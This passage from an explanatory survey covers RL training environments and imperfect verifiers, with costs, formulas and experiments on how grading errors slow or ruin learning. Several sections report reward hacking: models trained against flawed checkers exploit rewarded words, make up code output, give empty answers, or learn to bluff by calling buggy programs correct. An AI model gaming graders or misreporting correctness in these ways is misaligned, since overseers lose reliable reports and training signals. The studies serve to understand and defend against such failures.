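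The graders check the final state of the files and websites, so an agent may reach it by any route. Ordinary programs test most of the checkpoints, which average 27 per task. AI judges assess things like whether an email suits its context, and account for 11.5% of the total score.

Even a simple check can have a loophole. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops, a driving route will pass. To find such faults, the designers had a coding agent write tests, two people complete each task, and several frontier models attempt it. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment, and that achieving it took many rounds of repairs.

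A simple website copy costs about $20,000, and an accurate copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Each task usually costs another $200 to $2,000. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT Agent. A $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks would add only $100 to the cost of each, and developers can reuse the copy for later models.

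Models already help build programming environments. Kourabi and Dylan Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated project that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public code. A language model wrote the installation instructions, and a program kept a task only if at least one test failed before the known fix and every test that had failed then passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks.

There is no ready-made test of whether a copied website behaves like the original. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone has AI write the copies and that the results are too buggy to be useful. The *OSWorld 2.0* team also tried using a language model to come up with tasks. Its ideas came with unrealistic files, combined unrelated steps and often left loopholes, so trained staff wrote about 90% of the final tasks. Dwarkesh Patel expects better coding models to remove this bottleneck,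 and today's models are much better at programming than those of early 2026.

Even an accurate copy of a website may be too simple. Yue argues in *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* that copies leave out parts of the real web. Yue's company, Browser Use, builds tasks from its users' activity and runs them on live websites, which makes the tasks more realistic but harder to repeat exactly.

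### Investors' judgements as an answer key

Some office work is easy to repeat, but only insiders know the right answers. For example, a model can classify the same news article any number of times, but whether an investor should read it is a matter of judgement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes how researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater trained a model on such judgements.

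The study used six tasks that investors find trivial. Three involve deciding whether an article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going, and whether a research document helps to answer a question. The other three involve separating new content from boilerplate. The investors marked an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant and an article about a fall in share prices after Trump threatened China with tariffs as relevant. They found it hard to explain how they made such decisions.

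Frontier models got about 50% right with a bare description of each task. Detailed instructions from the investors raised this to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods of improving the instructions brought no further gain. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

The researchers first bought labels from non-experts, and many were wrong. Having experts redo all of them would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the labels and tested it on the same examples. An expert reviewed each example where the model's answer differed from the label, because either the example was difficult or the label was wrong. This method can miss consistent mistakes. If the first labellers had marked every small stock-market listing as important, the model would have learned to do the same, and no expert would have seen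 those labels.

With the corrected labels, the researchers trained Qwen3-235B, an open model. Ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%. They then made three changes. Each update used examples from only one task, with the tasks taking turns. A different formula limited the size of the updates. The third change penalised the model, here the student, for drifting away from a teacher, which was an earlier version of itself:

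adjusted reward = reward − β × average of (student's log-probability − teacher's log-probability)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers computed advantages without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Every 20 steps, the current model became the new teacher if it had achieved the best score so far on a separate set of examples. The table shows the accuracy when the researchers removed one part of the recipe at a time.

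| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 84.7% |
| Tasks not taking turns | 72.2% |
| Original update formula | 74.6% |
| No teacher | 72.4% |
| Untrained model as permanent teacher | 81.6% |

Removing any one of the three changes made the model perform about as well as with ordinary GRPO and worse than the best frontier model, so the expert labels alone were not enough. With all three changes, it made 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost 13.8 times less to run.

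The study shows that a company can save its experts' time by sending them only the disputed examples. It doesn't show how small an expert-labelled dataset can be, because the researchers give neither the number of examples nor the share that experts reviewed. Bridgewater (2026), a later study of translating questions into database queries, supports the emphasis on clean labels. According to the study, errors in the standard training data hold models back. After training on corrected data, an open model beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 on an expert-checked test.

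Both companies benefit from the result. Thinking Machines Lab sells the training service that the researchers used, and Bridgewater's own version of the study promotes its plan to build an "artificial investor". The comparison also favoured the trained model because the right answers depended on Bridgewater's private ways of working, as PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* points out. The model learned what Bridgewater's investors want to read, but the study didn't test whether reading it leads to better investments.

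### Grading finished work

A slide deck or a report has no single correct version, so OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) has experts compare a model's result with a professional's and choose the better one. Its 1,320 tasks span 44 occupations and are based on real work by professionals. They include filing a tax return for an invented person and making a commercial from stock footage. In January 2026 Kourabi and Dylan Patel reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of the time.

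Such comparisons are far too slow for training. OpenAI also offers an automatic grader for 220 of the tasks, but calls it experimental. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the researchers do not consider it "a full substitute" for experts.

An automatic grader that matched the experts' judgments perfectly might still reward appearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that more than 80% of the finished products were PDFs, spreadsheets or other formatted files. Claude Opus 4.1 had a fairly high overall win rate but was far behind people on plain-text tasks. A model trained to win such comparisons could learn to improve the layout before the content.

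Replacing comparisons with a rubric can hide large differences. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Anthropic lists nearly equal rubric scores for Gemini 4 Carbon (61.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (61.2%), but their Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head results, are 1611 and 1800. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about three in four comparisons between them, yet a reward based on the rubric would be nearly the same for both.

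SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a rival to GDPval, in November 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their 206 tasks cover fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology.

A model can do well on such tests without being able to do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. On one of the two, the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, more than double Fable 5.1's 17.9%. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

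### Tasks without a second attempt

Dwarkesh Patel's hardest examples are building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and getting a candidate elected. The results are often easy to check, but each attempt takes place in the real world and can last months or years.

Suppose a model runs a Senate campaign and its candidate wins by 2,000 votes. The model has made thousands of decisions about advertisements, speeches and staff, and some of them probably lost votes. Finding out which decisions helped would require holding the same election many times with different decisions. By Ord's measure, the victory provides at most one bit of information from a year's work. Further elections would provide more, but they would have different candidates and voters, and opponents who had studied the first campaign.

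A developer can still copy parts of these jobs, such as the accounting software a business uses, but the people who respond to the model's decisions are hard to copy. A model can trade the same day a thousand times using recorded share prices, but those prices don't react to its orders as a real market would. A developer could run a simulated election any number of times, but real elections are too rare to correct the simulation's errors quickly. Patel concludes that models will have to learn such skills from small amounts of real experience, and proposes that they continue learning after their release.

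## Which grading errors slow learning and which ruin it

Formal checks give wrong grades too, even in mathematics and programming. Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates for them in their survey.

### How often formal checks are wrong

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key rarely accept wrong answers but reject many right ones. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86–93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35–58% of the right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of those had been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the settings. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, which had been rewritten in mathematically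 identical forms.

Software tests more often accept wrong code than reject correct code. When researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests. Tests can also be too strict. In one study, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected the known correct repair.

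### Youden's index

The simplest errors to analyse are random ones, where the chance of a wrong grade depends only on whether the attempt is good or bad. Two numbers then describe the verifier: the share of bad attempts it accepts (its false-positive rate) and the share of good attempts it rejects (its false-negative rate). Youden's index, J, combines them:

J = share of good attempts accepted − share of bad attempts accepted = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

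A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if the verifier accepts bad attempts more often than good ones. The table gives J for four verifiers, using error rates from Gupta and Joshi and from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). The first two verifiers graded the same set of mathematics problems.

| Verifier | Bad attempts accepted | Good attempts rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
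| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AI judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained grader for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, a trained grader, used on code | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects training with GRPO. A good attempt's expected reward is the share of good attempts that the verifier accepts, and a bad attempt's is the share of bad ones, so the two differ by J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves the difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ:

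average advantage of good attempts − average advantage of bad attempts = J ÷ σ

If the verifier accepts a share q of all attempts, σ is the square root of q(1 − q). Suppose half the attempts are good. A perfect verifier accepts 50% of attempts, so σ is 0.5 and the gap is 2. The AI judge in the table accepts 58.7%, so σ is 0.49 and the gap is 1.02. The model therefore learns about half as much per step with this judge as with a perfect verifier.

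Let p now be the share of bad attempts at a question. In a simplified model of training, it changes at this rate:

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The constant η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of learning. If J is above 0, bad attempts become rarer, and errors only slow this down. If J is 0, their frequency does not change systematically. If J is below 0, bad attempts become more common until the model makes no others.

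The equation also shows that a model that never succeeds cannot start learning, because p is 1 when every attempt is bad, which makes the last factor zero. Even with a perfect verifier, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts improves about 127 times as slowly as one that succeeds half the time. The AI judge slows that model by a further factor of about nine, because false positives far outnumber the real successes. A verifier with the same J that made only false negatives would slow it by a further factor of only 1.4. On hard problems, false positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives do, even at the same J.

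Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the test results. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training.

| J | Bad attempts accepted | Good attempts rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
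| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction near J = 0, as predicted. In theory, every run with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy, but 1,410 training steps were too few to test this. This prediction assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, the reward and the penalty balance at a point that depends on J, so a noisier verifier leads to lower accuracy however long training lasts.

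### Where the result fails

The theory fails when some kinds of wrong attempt pass more often than others. Suppose half of a model's attempts are right, and the verifier usually catches ordinary errors but always accepts one rare kind.

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of acceptance | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 90% | +0.78 |
| Ordinary error | 49% | 10% | −0.82 |
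| Error that always passes | 1% | 100% | +0.98 |

The verifier accepts 11.8% of all bad attempts, so J is 0.9 − 0.118, or about 0.78. By that measure it is better than every verifier in the first table except the rule-based checker. But the errors that always pass get a higher average reward than right answers, so training can lead the model to produce mostly those errors.

Accuracy would rise at first as ordinary errors disappeared, but the remaining bad attempts would increasingly be the kind that always passes. Once the ordinary errors were gone, J would be 0.9 − 1.0, or −0.1, even though the verifier had not changed. Accuracy collapsed at that value in Rad and colleagues' experiment. In this example, the rare error has an advantage only because the verifier rejects 10% of right answers. If it accepted every right answer, both would earn the same reward.

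### Planting errors in a perfect checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both random and learnable errors. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker to which they had added one type of error. The models initially got about one sum in five right. The table shows their accuracy on new sums after training.

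| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

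The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then usually solved the sum correctly. They stopped improving once nearly every response passed and earned the same reward. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues then tried rewarding 51 three-word phrases, each in a separate training run. The outcome depended mainly on how common the phrase was before training and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" both tended to appear in worse responses. "Reason step by" was in 12.8% of responses at the start, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%. "Let me verify" was in only 5.9%. It disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

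A loophole must also work reliably for models to exploit it. When "python" triggered a false positive only half the time, the models did not use it, because a right answer earned twice as much reward on average.

The checkers' initial error rates were poor predictors of model quality. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models, perhaps because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

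Learnable false negatives did less harm, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every response in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. But if a verifier rejects every answer on some subject, the model can't avoid the error and learns nothing about that subject.

For the milder loopholes, using the exact checker at every tenth step was enough to get stalled accuracy rising again, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept writing the rewarded word alongside correct reasoning.

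AI judges can have such loopholes without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve stock opening phrases. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which could pass. The padded medical replies that scored well with rubric graders are a milder case of the same problem.

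### Why some studies find noise harmless

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report much more tolerance of grading errors. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 Python problems and reversed every test result in a random share of the groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the score late in training was within one point of the score with correct grades, and with 30% it was about two points lower. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be more than one point.

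Reversing every grade in a group of attempts is a mild form of noise. It changes the sign of every advantage, so if it happens to 20% of groups, the average update still points the right way with 60% of its normal strength. If all the attempts in a group fail, reversing the grades marks them all as passes, and the model learns nothing in either case.

Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of 10%. One likely reason is that it creates false successes on problems the model can't solve. If all eight attempts fail and each result has a 10% chance of reversal, there is a 57% chance of at least one false success. GRPO then reinforces that false success strongly because it is rare in its group.

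Models also differ in how much grading error they tolerate. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. J was 0.2 for the Qwen model and 0.4 for the Llama model, so by J alone the Llama model had the better verifier.

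These results and the reports of collapse are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, although fragile models can fail. False positives that a model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse its progress. Some errors are neither random nor exploitable. In one study in the survey, the answer key contained wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 when all of it was. In another, faulty software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed results on new problems.

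How quickly a model improves can also decide the outcome. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) consider a model that reviews programs. The model can call a program buggy and give an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. It can also call the program correct, which no number of passed tests can prove. Suppose the model receives a reward of b whenever it answers "correct" and r for a confirmed bug, and its bug reports are confirmed with probability s. Calling a buggy program correct then gives a higher expected reward than reporting the bug whenever b is greater than s × r.

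Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on logic puzzles with the same structure. They set s × r to 95% of b, so bluffing initially earned slightly more than answering honestly. In all four runs with a real check, the model drifted towards bluffing, then recovered as its honest answers improved, and ended up honest on 68–85% of the puzzles where it could bluff. In four other runs, honest answers earned r at random, with the same average reward at the start. Better honest answers earned no extra reward, and all four runs collapsed into bluffing.

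### The dispute over random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. A reward assigned by coin toss has a J of 0, so it should have taught the model nothing. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, according to Gupta and Joshi.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, which caps how far one update can change a token's probability. The cap is proportional to the token's current probability, so likely tokens can gain more, which could strengthen useful behavior from earlier training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that the cap affected at most 0.2% of this model's tokens and that accuracy often rose without the cap. They argue that stronger models gain more because fewer of their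 attempts are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

Another explanation is that the model had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues object that a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers also gained from random rewards. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because both the stronger model and the original Llama showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers reported starting scores that were too low, which would exaggerate any gain.

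*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memorisation problem by generating new arithmetic problems. It applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. One version's average accuracy rose by 26.8 points from 13.5%, so memorised test questions can't fully explain the gain. But the effect was unreliable. Four of that version's eight runs produced most of its gain, and across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Reporting only the best run would be very misleading.

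In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Random rewards may therefore strengthen abilities or habits the model already has and the instruction brings out, such as working step by step. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that random rewards helped only on tasks that already suited the model. The mechanism is still disputed, but improvement during training clearly doesn't prove that the verifier's grades were any good.

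### What to measure before trusting a verifier

A developer can estimate J by having experts, or a slower and more accurate check, grade a sample of the model's own attempts. The false-positive and false-negative rates need separate estimates. Both need to be estimated early in training and again late, because the model's attempts change.

J is calculated from false positives as a share of the criteria that the answers failed, and false negatives as a share of those they met. Published error rates sometimes use a different denominator. For the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' science experiment, the published rates of 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives are shares of all verdicts, and together they make up the 24% of criteria on which the judge disagreed with the panel. Using them in the formula would give a J of 0.76. If the answers had met half of the criteria, the correct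 rates would be 39.6% and 8.8%, and J would be only 0.52.

A verifier can have a loophole even when its J is correct. A random sample of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of missing a kind of error that makes up 1% of attempts. Developers therefore also need to search for loopholes, for instance by submitting empty answers, stock phrases and wrong answers written in a convincing style. During training, they can re-grade some attempts with a trusted check and watch whether the two scores diverge. A comparison run with random rewards shows how much of an improvement depends on the grades.

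Higher accuracy on a fixed test set does not necessarily make a verifier a better reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that was far more accurate than a standard one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another study got a larger gain with less computation by sending only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected to a small second model. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

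Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from Qwen models. Of the survey's 46 training studies, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Other models can behave differently. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated less random noise than Qwen2.5-7B, but in another experiment it was less prone to reward hacking than Qwen models of similar size. The survey found no training studies of verifier errors for agents that carry out long tasks.

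## Whether graders can improve together with the models they train

A fixed verifier tends to become less reliable as the model it trains improves, so many researchers want the grader to improve too. They hope that a better model will make a better grader, which will train a still better model, and so on.

This cycle can fail at either step. Learning to do a task doesn't always teach a model to grade it. In the LeanPRM experiments, a small model got much better at solving problems but no better at finding errors in proofs. The new grader must also be accurate on the new model's work, which may contain errors that nobody had seen when they tested the grader. The grader must keep its Youden's index well above zero in every round, and must not give any kind of wrong answer a higher reward than the right one.

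Developers have tried three ways to improve graders together with the models they train. They let a model grade its own answers, update a separate grader as the model changes, or have two models argue before a judge.

### Majority votes as rewards

The simplest kind of self-grading is a vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and used the most common final answer as the answer key. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained directly on the test questions, without the real answers, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

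At the start of that run, the vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question, all wrong, and two of them agree while the other eight all differ. The two that agree are wrongly rewarded, but the other eight correctly get 0, so eight of the ten rewards are correct even though the vote is wrong. The model's actual answers were similarly scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of the total.

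The 92% is not very impressive, because a verifier that rejected every attempt would have graded about 87% of them correctly if 12.9% were right. GRPO also gives rewarded attempts the most weight when they are rare. In the example, the two rewarded attempts each have an advantage of +2 and the other eight have −0.5, so the update reinforces only a wrong answer. Most of the useful learning probably comes from questions where the vote is right, since every reward is then correct.

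Majority votes can become more accurate as the model improves. In one run, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. The improvement depends on what the model already knows. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, the same model improved from 25.9% to 71.2%, but on the hardest it improved only from 22.3% to 39.2%. Some of the gains may also have little to do with voting. Training on majority votes raised a larger model's MATH-500 score by 36.7 points, but random rewards had raised that model's score by 21.4 points in the *Spurious Rewards* experiment.

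### Why self-grading collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a model's beliefs. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the current model. If training continued until it had fully adapted to the current vote, the new probability would be:

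new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round thus multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β). If this factor is 2 and the answer starts at 40%, it rises to 57%, 73% and 84% in three rounds and eventually approaches 100%. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training steps make only part of this change, but in the same direction. In a test on one problem, with 1,024 attempts per vote, the leading answer's share rose from 12.7% to 99.8% in 50 steps.

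He and colleagues call this process sharpening. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right in only three runs. In the other 22, its confidence in its initial preferred answer increased.

Sharpening raises accuracy at first, because a right answer that is the most common, with 40% of the attempts, can end up with nearly all of them. But when the most common answer is wrong, the right one disappears. Gupta and Joshi report that the three models in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lost the right answer to 21.6% of problems and newly learned it for only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

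Training on one question changes the model's answers to others. If it didn't, accuracy would level off near the share of questions on which the right answer had the most votes at the start. Any habit that makes the model's attempts agree earns a reward on every question, and as more votes go wrong, training on them makes the model get still more questions wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw the accuracy of the votes fall steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply. When they used the true answers to leave out every wrong vote, training remained stable.

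He and colleagues looked for a way to avoid the collapse when training Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, voting worked as well as true labels, but in one run the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. They tried five self-generated rewards and tuned four training settings. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

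The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led the model to write very short answers, because every additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led it to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Accuracy declined more gradually when the reward was based on majority voting.

Collapse is common, but whether it happens depends on the number of training problems and the starting model. Training stayed stable over 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but not with 512 or more. This helps explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, got good results. For a Qwen model that had already learned from worked examples, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout training, while for a similar base model almost none were correct by step 200.

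In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which nearly all the votes were wrong, and the model still improved on other tests. Some of the early gains must therefore come from something other than learning right answers, perhaps from learning the required answer format.

A model grades itself more reliably when checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then checked its own arithmetic. The share of correct rewards dipped around step 200 as the model started to exploit its own checking, but then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzles. Medical and legal answers seldom allow such a simple check. They also rarely allow a vote among answers, since two good letters to a patient won't match word for word.

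### What a little outside checking does

In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each problem several times, and a formal check in Lean then tests the most common answer. A program translates the problem and that answer into a formal statement and searches for a proof. If it finds one, every attempt with that answer gets a reward of 1. Grading the whole group with one formal check saves computation.

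If no proof turns up, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search may have failed. Rewarding the most common answer anyway would bring back the original problem, and giving every attempt 0 would teach the model nothing. Chen and colleagues instead penalise the most common answer and favour the more common of the remaining ones. This keeps the model from settling on an unproved answer, but it sometimes penalises a right one.

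The method nearly matched training on true answers, averaging 35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison over nine benchmarks. It did so even though the formal check was imperfect. Gupta and Joshi report that 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were correct.

Buying true answers for some of the questions can also prevent collapse, if the developer chooses the questions well. Wang and colleagues measured how much a true answer would change the update:

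value of a label = length of (advantages from the true answer − advantages from the vote)

"Length" here means the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are right, the vote pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, and the label's value is 5.66. If the other three are wrong too, the true answer would only cancel the update, and the value is 2.83. If the vote was right, the label adds nothing. The best labels to buy are therefore those for questions the model sometimes gets right but is learning to get wrong.

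When 20% of the problems were given true answers, choosing those problems by this measure prevented collapse, but choosing them at random did not. Calculating the measure requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues' practical version trains two small networks to estimate the measure from signs such as the distribution and length of the answers. This version also discards questions whose votes look unreliable but that seem less worth labeling, so part of its benefit comes from ignoring bad votes.

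Even an inaccurate outside verifier can help if it only influences how attempts are weighted in a vote on the answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a verifier that uses tools gives some attempts more weight, so a popular wrong answer can lose. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25–39% of the attempts the verifier approved were correct, yet the weighted vote beat the ordinary one in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every attempt the verifier rejected made the results worse.

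### Graders that change with the model

A separate grader doesn't automatically share the model's beliefs, but the model can learn to exploit it. One response is to retrain the grader on whatever fooled it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that false positives had caused. But a new search found other phrases that the retrained graders wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time.

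A grader can also get worse when it changes, so there has to be a way to check that the new version is better. DeepSeekMath-V2 used human grades for this at first, then replaced them with repeated checks by the models themselves in the last two rounds. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) kept an outside standard throughout. Its system rewrites the code around the language models, including their instructions, tools and working procedures, without changing the models' weights. It makes edited copies of an agent, scores them, and makes further copies of the promising ones.

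The search runs in periods, and a single frozen grader scores the agents' work throughout each one. Meanwhile, the system edits graders and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. At the end of the period, a new grader replaces the old one only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on this set is higher than the old one's. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old grader, because scores from two graders aren't comparable. The periods grow longer as the search goes on, which limits the amount of rescoring.

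Under this rule, if every measured accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the true value, the new grader can be at most 6 points less accurate than the old one. This limit applies only to work like that in the fixed set, and an improved agent may make new kinds of error that the set doesn't contain.

For mathematical proofs, the fixed set consisted of olympiad proofs that people had graded. The evolved grader was more accurate on such proofs than the graders Iacob and colleagues compared it with. It is less clear that it produced a better prover. A panel of three AI graders, one of them the evolved grader itself, scored each prover's work from 0 to 7:

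| Prover | Average score | Average without the evolved grader | Proofs with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Found with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Found with evolving graders | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The standard errors of the average scores are about 0.4, so these differences could be due to chance. The lead over the prover designed by people disappears when the evolved grader is removed from the panel. Finding the prover in the last row also took about four times as much search as finding the one with a fixed grader.

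The difference was larger in the experiment on writing scientific papers. AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the writer developed with evolving graders, compared with 21.8% from the writer developed with a fixed one. No human reviewers read the papers. The fixed-grader search also produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this in their own system by collecting AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions. But this method rewards reviewers for rejecting every collected paper, although some may have deserved acceptance.

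The best evidence for evolving graders comes from programming, where an evolving code reviewer supplemented the software tests in the reward. The agent found with the reviewer solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent found without it.

Other systems change the tasks and keep the standard fixed. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrite their own procedures for finding proofs, while Lean checks each proof. Once the best agent solves more than 30% of the current tasks, the system replaces some of the tasks that every agent has solved. It introduces harder tasks as the best agent masters each level. Over 15 generations, the share of problems solved in a separate test set rose from 12.7% to 45.1%, though not steadily. With a fixed set of tasks, the best agent reached 32.0%.

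*CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a "coach" model that writes mathematics problems and a "player" model that solves them. The player's rewards come from majority votes. The coach's reward for a problem is:

coach's reward = player's average reward on the problem × change in the player's accuracy on a fixed test

If the player's accuracy on the fixed test falls, the coach loses reward for the problems it just set. The test thus controls which problems the player practises on, but doesn't correct a wrong vote on any of them. The player's accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points on average.

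### Two models before a judge

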